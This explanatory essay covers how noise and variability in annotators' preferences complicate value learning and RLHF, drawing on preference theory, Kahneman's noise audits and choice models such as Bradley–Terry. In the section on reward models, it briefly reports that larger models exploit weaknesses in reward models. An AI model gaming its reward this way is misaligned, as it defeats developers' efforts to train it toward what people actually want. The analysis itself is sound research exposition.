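# Variability and noise in human preferences as a problem for learning what people want from AI systems

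## Learning what people want from what they choose

Developers want AI systems to act on what people want, but few people can write down what they want as a set of rules. Developers therefore often use examples. They show someone two outputs, record which one the person picks, and train the system to produce more outputs of that kind. Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or statements so that an AI system can act on it. The people who compare or rate the outputs are called annotators.

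Suppose an annotator named Ruth compares two replies to a user's question. She prefers reply A on Monday, but when she sees the same pair on Thursday she prefers reply B. Another annotator, Karim, prefers B on both days, which makes three answers for B and one for A. Perhaps B is the better reply and Ruth made a mistake on Monday. Perhaps she changed her mind, or never cared which reply won. Or Ruth and Karim may want different things, in which case a system that serves both should answer them differently. The four answers are consistent with each of these explanations. Researchers call variability "noise" when it is unwanted, but nobody can say which part of this variability is unwanted without some view of what Ruth wants.

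### Preference, choice, judgement and utility

A preference is somebody's comparative evaluation, as when Ruth prefers A to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences from statements of fact, impersonal claims that A is better than B, and evaluations of a single item, such as "A is good".

A choice is an act, such as Ruth clicking on reply A. People often choose what they prefer, but Ruth might also click on A because B failed to load, or because she was following instructions to favour shorter replies. A judgement assesses a case against a standard, such as whether a reply is accurate. If the standard is clear and two people reach opposite judgements of the same reply, at least one of them is wrong. Preferences differ in this respect, because Ruth can like A and Karim can like B without either making an error. Utility is a number that represents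 how strongly a person favours an option, with a higher number for the option they prefer.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. On that definition, Ruth's click on Monday cannot differ from her preference, because her preference is defined by what she chooses. Economists largely did not follow Samuelson, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Researchers in value learning have their own reason not to, because anyone who calls some choices errors must hold that what people want can differ from what they choose.

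Annotation blurs the distinction between preference and judgement. A developer may ask annotators which reply is "more helpful", which sounds like a judgement against a standard, but annotators have to supply much of that standard themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether annotators' answers are preferences at all, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These annotators can give different answers even when they agree about everything in the replies. A developer who mistook their disagreement for a difference in values would personalise the system when it would be better to ask a clearer question.

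### What a consistent ranking requires

Utilities can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a person who considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also considers A at least as good as C. The ordering of numbers has both properties, so no utilities can match preferences that lack either one.

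Even when utilities exist, they may show only the order of a person's preferences. If Ruth ranks reply A above B and B above C, the scores 300, 2 and 1 represent her ranking as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gave the gaps between utilities a meaning by asking how people choose between lotteries. If Ruth is indifferent between getting B for certain and a fair coin toss between A and C, then B's utility is halfway between those of A and C.

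The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes George Schumm's example of failed transitivity. A shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball.

- She prefers box 1 to box 2, because box 1 has the more attractive red ball and the other colours seem equal to her.
- She prefers box 2 to box 3, because of the green ball, with the other colours again equal.
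- She prefers box 3 to box 1, because of the blue ball.

Each comparison has a sensible reason, but together the comparisons form a cycle. No assignment of utilities to the options can fit all of them, because it would have to satisfy u(1) > u(2) > u(3) > u(1).

A learner that assumes choices come from utilities will misread this shopper. Suppose she makes each comparison a hundred times and never changes her choice. A statistical model that gives each box a single score, and predicts her choices from the gaps between scores, fits best when all three scores are equal, because each box always wins one pairing and always loses the other. Equal scores predict a coin toss in every pairing, so the model would describe her as choosing at random even though her choices never vary.

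The best-known argument that circular preferences are a mistake concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. A dealer can trade her from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. She ends with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can begin again. The argument assumes that she can compare combinations of stamps and money, and that she will still pay something for each preferred swap however many she has already made. Even if both assumptions hold, the argument shows only that her preferences lose her money, and a learner can't use it to decide which of the three to correct.

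### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known method of value learning for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer starts with a language model that has been trained on a large body of text and can already answer questions, then proceeds in three steps.

First, the model writes two or more replies to the same prompt, and annotators record which they prefer. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that developers ask for comparisons because people can often tell which of two poems is better even when they could not write a good one. The design of the form affects the answers. Some forms use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early form for its Claude models had eight points and no tie, so an indifferent annotator still had to lean one way. Almost every developer then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected",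 which makes a slight preference indistinguishable from a strong one.

The developer next fits a reward model, which gives each reply a number meant to predict how much people would prefer it. Fitting adjusts the model until the replies that annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that a person would choose one over the other. If the four answers from Ruth and Karim were the only data, B's score would exceed A's by just enough to predict that B is chosen three times in four. Four annotators who each answered once and held firm preferences, three for B and one for A, would produce exactly the same scores, so the scores cannot show whether one person gave two different answers.

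In the last step, the language model writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Annotators do not rate these replies during training, so the reward model stands in for them, and its faults affect the result. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's account of how it trained a large open model, reports that larger and more capable models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model. A quirk in how annotators answered can therefore grow into a regular pattern in the finished system's replies.

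Lambert argues that the theory behind the single score does not fit the data. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences are complete and transitive, and meet two further conditions on lotteries, chooses as if maximising expected utility. Lambert says that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and wording, can be circular when the options are complex, and have many dimensions that developers reduce to one number. Circular preferences violate transitivity, whereas a person whose preferences drift may have one consistent ranking on Monday and another on Thursday, which is a problem because the theorem describes only one ranking at a time. Lambert's conclusion is too sweeping for easy cases. Ghafouri and colleagues, who also criticise current practice, accept that annotators probably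 have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than the other.

### Where human comparisons still enter training

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of errors in reward signals, distinguishes RLHF from two alternatives. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. With rubric-based rewards, the developer breaks quality into explicit criteria, another language model assesses the output on each criterion, and the results are combined into a single score.

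Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes in detail how one laboratory divides this work. The company trained three specialist models and then merged them. One covered science and mathematics, another coding and the use of software tools, and the third helpfulness and safety, where a machine can less easily check success. Human preferences matter most in training the third specialist, whose reward model learned only from the preferences of human annotators from several vendors. The training data consist of groups of replies side by side, with a score from 1 to 5 for each reply.

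Even there, human feedback is combined with other signals. AI judges supply feedback that the developers can change quickly, without collecting new human data and retraining the reward model. Programs check whether replies follow instructions such as "use fewer than 10 words". For some prompts, a lower-priority reward counts only when all the replies in a group tie on the higher-priority ones, and in training on instructions, the checks on those instructions come first. The developer has also decided in advance that safety overrides what annotators seem to like, so a reply that breaks the safety policy receives the minimum reward, however highly the reward model scores it. Microsoft AI had evidence that this was necessary, because in an audit the reward model still gave a score of 3 or more to 87.8% of the replies that broke the policy.

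Developers also use human comparisons to test finished models. In Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), professional raters compared the model with competitors on 1,276 tasks without knowing which model wrote each reply, and they preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company values these comparisons as a direct signal of whether better benchmark scores mean a better experience for users.

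Other developers rely on human preferences to different degrees. NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) with verifiable rewards across 21 environments, then on software engineering, and finally with RLHF. The reward model, which NVIDIA also used in the first stage, learned from human preference datasets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers, but states that later training aims for behaviour in line with a constitution, a document describing the values the company wants the model to have. DeepSeek has gone further in reducing human input. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced the conventional reward model, which returns a single number, with the language model itself, which evaluates replies using rubrics and only a minimal set of human annotations.

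The term RLHF has broadened. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, it means training against a reward model that someone else had already published. The developers collected no new human labels. They took the prompts for this stage from an older preference dataset but did not train on its recorded preferences.

Human comparisons have become less common mostly for tasks where a program can check the answer. They are still used to judge helpfulness, tone and style, where error is hardest to tell from taste because there is no answer key. Rubrics do not remove this difficulty, since somebody must still decide which criteria to include and how much each should count.

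### Three kinds of variation and four readings of a changed answer

Preferences vary between people, as Ruth's and Karim's may. They also vary between societies, so annotators from one country might agree closely with one another and still be a poor guide to what users elsewhere want. And one person's preferences vary over time, as when Ruth answers the same question differently on Monday and Thursday. Measuring each kind of variation requires different data. A developer who collects one answer per question from each annotator will see plenty of disagreement but cannot tell how much of it would appear if the same person answered twice.

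According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the usual RLHF procedure assumes that each annotator has a preference about the replies, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Much recent criticism concerns the third assumption, because disagreement may reflect real differences in values. Ruth's two answers raise doubts about whether she has a settled preference and whether the form captured it.

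One explanation for her change is that she preferred B all along and on Monday misread a line or pressed the wrong button. If so, her Monday answer was an error by her own standards, and she would withdraw it if someone pointed it out. Averaging over many answers is a sound remedy for such slips as long as they are equally likely in both directions.

The form itself can cause errors that favor one reply over the other, for instance if Ruth tends to pick the reply on the left and A was on the left on Monday. Ghafouri and colleagues classify such answers as measurement artifacts, and the remedy is to fix the form or screen the annotators. Averaging would not help if every annotator saw the replies in the same order, because the errors would all favor the same reply.

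Ruth may instead have changed her mind between Monday and Thursday, because she learned something or her tastes changed. In that case, both answers were right when she gave them, and averaging them would describe a preference she never held. A learner should expect her to choose B from now on, but whether her later preference deserves more weight than her earlier one is partly an ethical question.

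She may also have had no prior view and formed a preference on the spot each time, which psychologists call a constructed preference. She might have chosen A on Monday because she noticed it was brief, and B on Thursday because she noticed it was kind. Her answers would then be some evidence that she cares about brevity and kindness, but a weak guide to what she would choose when she notices something else.

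Ruth may also have had no preference and answered only because the form required it. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. It differs from indifference, which is a considered view that the two replies are equally good. A learner can't infer anything about Ruth's values from non-attitudes, however many it collects.

RLHF works best when disagreement is mostly random error. Ghafouri and colleagues give three conditions for this: annotators share an understanding of what they are evaluating, their views persist across time and context, and the annotation form captures those views without systematic distortion. Comparing a correct sum with an incorrect one plausibly meets all three conditions, but comparing two competent poems, or two ways of answering a grieving user, may fail any of them.

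## What noise means in research on human judgement

The best-known account of noise in human decisions is *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It concerns professionals who are supposed to agree, such as two doctors examining the same patient, and defines noise as unwanted variability in judgements of the same problem. A "judge" in the book is anyone who assesses a case, so an annotator who rates AI outputs counts as one. How well the account fits annotators depends mostly on whether the variability in their ratings is unwanted.

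### Bias and noise

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use teams at a shooting range to explain how noise differs from bias. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bullseye, perhaps because the rifle has a bent sight. A noisy team's shots scatter widely around the bullseye, with no tendency to miss in one direction.

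The same distinction applies to any judgement that has a true value. The error is the difference between the judgement and the true value. Bias is the average of the errors, and noise is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. The average of the squared errors then has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right premium for an insurance policy is $1,000, and two underwriters, the specialists who price policies, quote $1,100 and $1,300. Their errors are $100 and $300, so the bias, or average error, is $200. Each quote is $100 from the average quote, so the noise is $100. The mean squared error is (100² + 300²) / 2 = 50,000, which equals 200² + 100². Reducing either bias or noise therefore improves accuracy, even if the other stays the same.

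Errors in opposite directions do not cancel when each judgement takes effect separately. If an insurer overprices one policy and underprices another, it loses the first customer and loses money on the second policy. When an organisation averages several people's judgements of the same case, their errors can offset each other. Averaging four independent quotes for one policy halves the noise but does not change the bias.

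Kahneman and his co-authors then show the targets from the back, where the bullseye is not visible. Viewers can still see how scattered the shots are, but not whether they are centred on the bullseye. Researchers can likewise measure noise without knowing the true value, which they cannot do for bias. This makes the method attractive for preference data, which has no answer key. The analogy is limited, however, because a target has a bullseye even when nobody can see it, while a preference may have no true value.

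### The noise audit

An organisation can measure noise by running what the book calls a noise audit. It writes a set of realistic cases and gives them to employees who do interchangeable work. Each employee judges every case alone and gives a precise answer, such as a price in dollars. The organisation then calculates how much the answers to each case differ.

Kahneman recalled in a 2018 interview, reproduced on the blog Conversable Economist, that his interest in noise began with such an exercise at an insurance company. About 50 underwriters priced the same cases for insuring financial firms against fraud. To express the noise as a percentage, Kahneman took two underwriters at random and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two premiums. For quotes of $1,100 and $1,300, the result is 17%.

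Executives expected a difference of about 10%. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55% for underwriters and 43% for the adjusters who decide how much to pay on a claim. At 55%, one underwriter might quote $725 and another $1,275 for the same customer. Kahneman's figures in the 2018 interview were about 50% for underwriters and 58% for adjusters, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but all of them are several times what the executives expected.

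### Splitting noise into parts

The book calls the total variability among people judging the same cases system noise, and divides it twice:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise arises because some judges give higher ratings on average than others. In one study of American asylum cases, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although judges received cases at random. Stable pattern noise consists of lasting differences in how particular judges respond to particular cases. For example, a judge who is lenient overall may be severe with fraudsters. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times. When software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their answers differed by 71% on average.

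A small example shows how to calculate the parts. Annotators A and B each rate two replies from 0 to 100, on two occasions.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Annotator's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 75, then 65 | 35, then 25 | 50 |
| Annotator B | 65, then 55 | 65, then 55 | 60 |
| Reply's average | 65 | 45 | 55 |

- For level noise, compare the annotators' averages, 50 and 60, with the overall average of 55. Each is 5 points away, so the level part is 5² = 25.
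- For stable pattern noise, work out what each annotator would give if they differed only in level. A would average 60 for reply 1 and 40 for reply 2, and B would average 70 and 50. In fact A averages 70 and 30, and B averages 60 and 60. Every figure is 10 points off, so the stable pattern part is 10² = 100.
- For occasion noise, compare each rating with that annotator's own average for that reply. The gap is always 5 points, so the occasion part is 5² = 25.

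The parts add up to 150, which matches a direct calculation. The four ratings of reply 1 have a variance of 50 and the four ratings of reply 2 have a variance of 250, which average to 150. System noise is the square root of 150, or about 12 points. The gap between the two replies' average ratings, 65 and 45, does not count as noise because it reflects what the annotators have in common.

Different remedies reduce different parts. If each annotator rated each reply four times and the developer averaged the results, the occasion part would fall from 25 to about 6, provided the fluctuations were independent. The other 125 would remain no matter how often A and B repeated their ratings.

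In RLHF, developers usually ask annotators to compare replies instead of rating them. This removes level noise, because a generous annotator is generous to both replies. Annotator A would pick reply 1 every time, since A's lowest rating for it is 65 and A's highest for reply 2 is 35. Annotator B likes the replies equally, so B's pick would depend on the occasion. A developer who saw only the picks might mistake B's indifference for carelessness.

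### What the sentencing judges disagreed about

One of the book's main examples is a study of sentencing by courtroom judges. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) interviewed 264 American federal judges and analysed the sentences that 208 of them gave in 16 fictional cases. Each case was a card listing seven facts about a bank robbery or a fraud, including the offender's age, criminal record and role, and the amount of money involved. The judges unanimously recommended prison in only three of the cases. In one case the average prison term was 1.1 years, but one judge chose 15 years.

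Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms, and differences in the judges' average severity accounted for 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, most of them between judge and case, as when one judge treats robbery as far worse than fraud and another treats them as similar. The 45% reflects the facts on the cards. Of the other 55%, level noise (the differences in average severity) makes up about 38% and pattern noise (the interactions) about 62%.

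Each judge sentenced each case only once, so Clancy and colleagues could not measure how much a sentence would have changed on another day. Any such changes are included in the 34%. But much of that figure comes from consistent differences in how judges respond to the facts of a case. Their differing reactions to the type of offence alone explain 11.7% of all the variance in prison terms, and a passing mood is unlikely to make a judge harsher on robbers across eight robbery cards.

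The judges' stated aims also differed. Each judge named the main goal of the sentence in four of the 16 cases, and a majority chose the same goal in only three of the 16. General deterrence, which means discouraging other people from offending, made up about a third of the answers. The rest were deterring the individual offender, keeping them away from the public, rehabilitation and retribution. Two judges can read a card correctly and apply their aims consistently but still give different sentences because they disagree about what punishment is for, and the audit counts that disagreement as noise.

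### Judgement and taste

The book covers only matters of judgement, in which people expect what the authors call "bounded disagreement". Two doctors may reasonably differ about a hard case, but each thinks there is a right answer and would be troubled if the other's diagnosis were wildly different. The authors exclude matters of taste. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. In his account, noise is a problem when an organisation makes decisions and wants them to be consistent.

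The same calculation applies on both sides of this line, and psychologists who study taste already use it. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, asked 95 women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale. The women rated everything again a week later. About half were told to follow their own taste, and the results below come from that group. Leder and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in ratings came from the picture, from the rater, and from the combination of rater and picture. They call the last of these "private taste", which is stable pattern noise in the book's terms.

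The table converts these results into the three parts of noise. It leaves out the variance that the raters shared and counts any change between the two sessions as occasion noise.

| Ratings | Level | Stable pattern | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators A and B in the example | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| Prison terms, from Clancy and colleagues | 38% | 62% for both pattern parts together | not measured separately |
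| Liking for abstract art, from Leder and colleagues | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Attractiveness of faces, from Leder and colleagues | 18% | 46% | 36% |

More than half of the "noise" in ratings of abstract art was lasting differences in what people liked. A noise audit of visitors to an art gallery would therefore produce a high figure that didn't measure mistakes. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* found a similar pattern for voices, with private taste making up 59% to 75% of the variance that was stable over time, depending on the style of singing or speech.

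Stable pattern noise is also large in fields where judgements can be mistaken. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein tentatively suggest that it is usually the largest of the three parts and occasion noise the smallest. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of earlier research, likewise found stable pattern noise more prominent than occasion noise. A radiologist who regularly overlooks one kind of tumour is making an error, and that error adds to stable pattern noise. The size of stable pattern noise therefore does not show whether it consists of differences in taste or mistakes.

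Comparing how well people agree with one another and with themselves gives a better clue. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports both as correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement. When people rated unfamiliar faces for gender twice, their own two ratings correlated at 0.87 and different people's ratings at 0.79, so they agreed with others almost as well as with themselves. For ratings of how dominant a face looked, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. A small gap suggests that people are applying a common standard, while a large gap shows that their standards differ but not whether any of them is wrong.

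In the example of A and B, the stable pattern part is 100 out of 150, so two thirds of the "noise" may only be a difference in what A and B like. Perhaps A wants short replies and reply 2 is long, while B doesn't mind length. A developer who treated the 100 as error might train both annotators until they gave reply 2 the same rating. System noise would fall sharply, but the developer would no longer know that users who share A's taste dislike reply 2.

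The level part is ambiguous too. B may be easier to please than A, or may just use higher numbers for the same degree of liking. Leder and colleagues calculate private taste both with and without level differences. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* leaves them out of its estimate of private taste because they may reflect only how people use the scale.

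Error is therefore most likely to be found in the occasion part, which is a sixth of the total. But calling even this variation error assumes that A has a settled opinion of each reply and sometimes misreports it. Defending that assumption requires a philosophical account of how people can be wrong about their own preferences. *Noise in Cognition (2024)* proposes that the brain uses randomness to explore alternative hypotheses, which would make variation within a person part of how thinking works rather than a malfunction. That would explain why the variation exists, but a useful process can still produce a wrong answer on a given day.

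### Auditing annotators

A noise audit is well suited to annotation tasks where everyone shares a standard. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) examined the human answers that researchers use to score AI systems on tests of common sense. One of the tests has 2,000 short sentences, such as "He drinks milk", which annotators label plausible or implausible. Researchers usually publish a single label for each sentence as the truth, but Kejriwal and colleagues collected several and found that noise could change estimates of human performance by almost 10% and of ChatGPT's by more than 4%.

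Kejriwal and colleagues' figures for pattern noise are not comparable with the book's. They first define it as the spread of the sentences' average labels, which can be large even when all the annotators agree. If everyone labels the same 60 sentences plausible and the other 40 implausible, the formula gives 0.49. They recognise this and propose a second formula, which measures how much the amount of disagreement varies from sentence to sentence. It gives zero when everyone agrees, but also when the annotators split evenly on every sentence. In that case, the book's pattern noise would be high if who disagreed with whom changed from sentence to sentence.

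Researchers now apply the same kind of analysis to AI systems that act as judges. For example, *Can We Trust This Evaluation? (2026)* counts both the items and the judges among the sources of variation in the measurements.

Whether disagreement between human annotators counts as noise depends on what the developer hired them to do. Annotators who check replies against a written safety policy are doing interchangeable work, so if two of them reach opposite verdicts, the developer has good reason to want less variation, just as an insurer does. Annotators who say which reply they like better are closer to a sample of future users. The developer needs to know how they differ, and Kahneman's exemption for film reviewers applies to them. Many RLHF projects ask for both kinds of answer in one question, such as which reply is "better overall", so no audit can measure how much of the disagreement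 is unwanted.

### Critics and replies

Several reviewers objected that the subject was older than the book suggested. Kumar, in *Measurement a judgment call*, calls it an old problem and links it to classical test theory, in which a person's observed score is a true score plus an error, and the average of many scores estimates the true score. But Kumar credits the book with going further by separating level, pattern and occasion noise. Leder and colleagues had made much the same separation five years earlier, using a method from generalizability theory, an established branch of measurement research.

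Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) make the more detailed complaint in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*. Researchers in their field have used a method called judgement analysis to study inconsistency and disagreement since 1955. They show one person many cases, each described by a set of facts, and fit an equation that predicts the person's judgements from those facts. The equation represents the person's "policy", which is the weight they give to each fact. The researchers count whatever the equation doesn't predict as inconsistency.

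Doherty and colleagues equate policy with the book's stable pattern noise, and inconsistency with its occasion noise. The second match is loose, because a person may react consistently to something the equation omits. The first raises a serious objection to the book's vocabulary, because calling differences between policies noise dismisses them before anyone has examined them. A policy reflects the judge's goals, values, training and experience, and differences between policies often come from "honest differences of opinion".

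One of the studies they describe concerns preferences directly. Forty accounting students who were about to graduate evaluated 160 imaginary job offers, each with 19 attributes. The researchers calculated how much weight each student gave to each attribute, and 11 students later came back and tried to pick out their own set of weights from all 40. Seven succeeded, when the chance of guessing correctly was one in 40. The group was small and had volunteered to return, but luck is very unlikely to explain the result. Most of these students could recognise their own weights, which suggests that the weights were more than a flaw in their judgement.

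In an email to the three critics, Kahneman (2022) took responsibility for leaving their work out of the book. He had spent months on a chapter about it but gave up because there was too much to explain to general readers. He accepted that pattern noise is part of what they call policy, but argued that the book defines noise for systems in which individuals speak for an organisation and should speak with a single voice. This answers the objection for insurers, but it leaves the definition not covering people who speak only for themselves, such as the students who evaluated jobs.

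The economist John Kay, in *Book Review (2021)*, argues that the account fails even for the courts. No single prison sentence is correct, because sentences serve several goals and judges may legitimately weigh them differently. Kay also sees no reason to give special weight to the average sentence. The average minimises error only if error is measured as squared distance, whereas the median minimises absolute distance. In the example of A and B, the average rating of reply 2 is 45, which is far from what either annotator thinks of it.

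The survey by Clancy and colleagues supports Kay's premise, since the judges pursued different goals. But variation can be unwanted even when no answer is correct. Chance often decides which judge hears a case, and two offenders with identical records who serve different terms can object to the unequal treatment without knowing what the right term would be. Differences in preference seldom give grounds for this complaint. Two people who receive different replies because they like different things have not been treated unfairly.

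Kay also values disagreement as a source of progress, because societies learn by trial and error and differences between judges or underwriters supply the trials. Kahneman had already granted part of this in the 2018 interview, where he said that noise is useful when some process selects among the differing judgements and is otherwise only harmful. Insurance markets do select, because companies with good underwriters outperform the others. But this does little for the customer who received the bad quote, or for a company that never compares its underwriters' quotes and so cannot learn from the differences.

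Doherty and colleagues describe a procedure that keeps the information in a disagreement and still produces one answer. The American agency that regulates trucking safety had found that identical violations drew fines that varied by region and investigator. In 2005 it brought investigators together to set fines for a series of test cases, much as in a noise audit. The facilitators then showed them the weight each had given to criteria such as culpability and past conduct. The investigators had not known that their weights differed. They discussed which weights were right, tested the results in the field and agreed on a formula, which the agency distributed to all its investigators.

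## Statistical models of inconsistent choice

A noise audit measures how much people's answers vary, but it does not turn those answers into utilities. If Ruth picks reply A seven times in ten, estimating how strongly she prefers A requires an assumption about the other three choices, and the one most developers make is about a century old.

### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two things on successive occasions gives different answers. He concluded that the impression each thing makes must fluctuate. A sample of handwriting, for example, sometimes looks a little better than usual and sometimes a little worse. The sample's scale value is the impression it makes most often, and its dispersion is the standard deviation of the impressions around that value. The observer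 picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment, and so sometimes picks the one with the lower scale value.

Thurstone defined the scale so that each sample's impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. His law then converts the share of wins into a distance:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the scale values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the dispersions, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. A generous mood raises the judged value of both samples, which makes r positive. x₁₂ depends only on how often sample 1 wins and comes from a table of the normal distribution. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.61 for 73% and 1 for 84%. In the simplest version of the law, the dispersions are equal and the fluctuations are independent, so a sample that wins 73% of the time is about 0.87 dispersions ahead.

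In a random utility model, a person picks the option with the highest utility after a random term has been added to each. Choice rates depend on the size of the random terms as well as on the utilities, so equal choice rates need not mean equal differences in value. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone considered three specimens, A, B and C. Impressions of B vary 1.5 times as widely as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as widely as impressions of B. B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, yet the difference in value between B and C is 1.5 times the difference between A and B.

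In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone wrote that the law ideally applies to a single observer who judges each pair several hundred times. RLHF annotators seldom see a pair twice, so developers rely on his extension of the law to groups in which each person judges each pair once. He considered that extension safe if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens, but annotators who want different things from a reply are split in this way.

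### The Bradley–Terry model and Luce's axiom

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula. Each option has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another option is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. An option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 three times in four. If utility is the logarithm of strength, the formula becomes

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

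This is the logistic function behind most reward models. For Ruth's and Karim's four answers, it puts B's utility about 1.1 (the logarithm of 3) above A's. Its curve is very close to Thurstone's normal curve. In a later review, *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley listed food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable uses of such comparisons.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects different derivations of the formula. One derivation defines a measure of simplicity for models of paired comparison and shows that, under plausible constraints, Bradley–Terry is the simplest. Because different starting points lead to the same formula, a good fit is weak evidence about why a person's answers vary.

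In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula by assuming that, in a choice among any number of options, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing x and y stays the same whatever else is available. It follows that each option has a strength, and that a person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total strength of the available options.

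The axiom fails when some options are near-copies, an objection that the economist Gerard Debreu raised in 1960. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to pick a short reply or a long one, and the developer adds a second long reply that differs from the first by one word. Luce's rule now gives each reply a third of her choices. More plausibly, she still picks the short reply half the time and splits the rest between the two long ones. In a random utility model, Luce's rule follows if the random terms are independent and have a skewed distribution called the Gumbel distribution. Near-copies break the independence because whatever makes one appealing on a given day also makes the other appealing.

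### The noisily rational agent

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Its designers needed a rule for people who pursue their goals imperfectly, since a learner that assumed perfect choice would find a single mistake impossible to explain. In 2007 the computer scientists Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed that the probability of an action rises exponentially with the value the agent can expect from it. Researchers call such an agent "noisily rational" or "Boltzmann-rational", after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same shape. With two options the rule is

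P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

β measures how reliably the person picks the option with higher utility. When β is 0, both options are equally likely to be picked. As β grows, the chance of picking the option with higher utility approaches 100%. If the difference in utility is 1, the chance is 62% for β = 0.5, 73% for β = 1, 88% for β = 2 and over 99% for β = 5.

Choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in utility. A person who picks x 73% of the time may have β = 1 and a utility difference of 1, or β = 0.5 and a difference of 2. In the second case, the person cares twice as much about getting x, but their choices are half as sensitive to differences in utility, so they pick x equally often.

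Within one person's data this does little harm if β is constant, because utilities have no natural unit and the learner can set β to 1, as the Bradley–Terry model does implicitly. But if β varies, the learner can mistake noisier choices for weaker preferences. If Ruth reads carefully and Karim skims, a learner that uses the same β for both will infer that Karim cares less about the differences between replies. Similarly, if everyone judges poems less reliably than recipes, a learner that uses the same β for both will infer that people care less about poems. Unequal dispersions in Thurstone's model have the same effect.

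### Where the randomness comes from

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) lists several interpretations of the random term: noise in how a person perceives the options, temporary changes in taste, and differences between people in a population. Even for a single person, the randomness can enter in three ways, which lead to different predictions.

- **Added error.** The person has fixed utilities, but a random error distorts each one at the moment of choice. This is the model behind the logistic formula.
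- **Fluctuating tastes.** The person chooses exactly what they want at the time, but the weight they give to each quality changes from one occasion to the next.
- **Slips.** The person has fixed preferences and follows them, except that they sometimes give the wrong answer for reasons unrelated to utility, such as pressing the wrong button.

Suppose Ruth scores replies for kindness and brevity, and on average gives the two equal weight. Under added error, β is 1. Under fluctuating tastes, her weight on kindness is equally likely to be any value from 30% to 70%. Under slips, she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The table shows how often she would pick reply A.

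| Pair | Added error | Fluctuating tastes | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 4 points better on both qualities | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| A is 0.2 points better on both qualities | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| A is 5 points kinder, B is 4 points briefer | 62% | 64% | 90% |

If random error is added to utility, a choice is hard when the two replies differ little in utility, even if one is just the other with a spelling mistake corrected. If tastes fluctuate, a choice is hard only when each reply has merits the other lacks, so Ruth always picks the corrected version. Slips are equally common for every pair, including the easiest.

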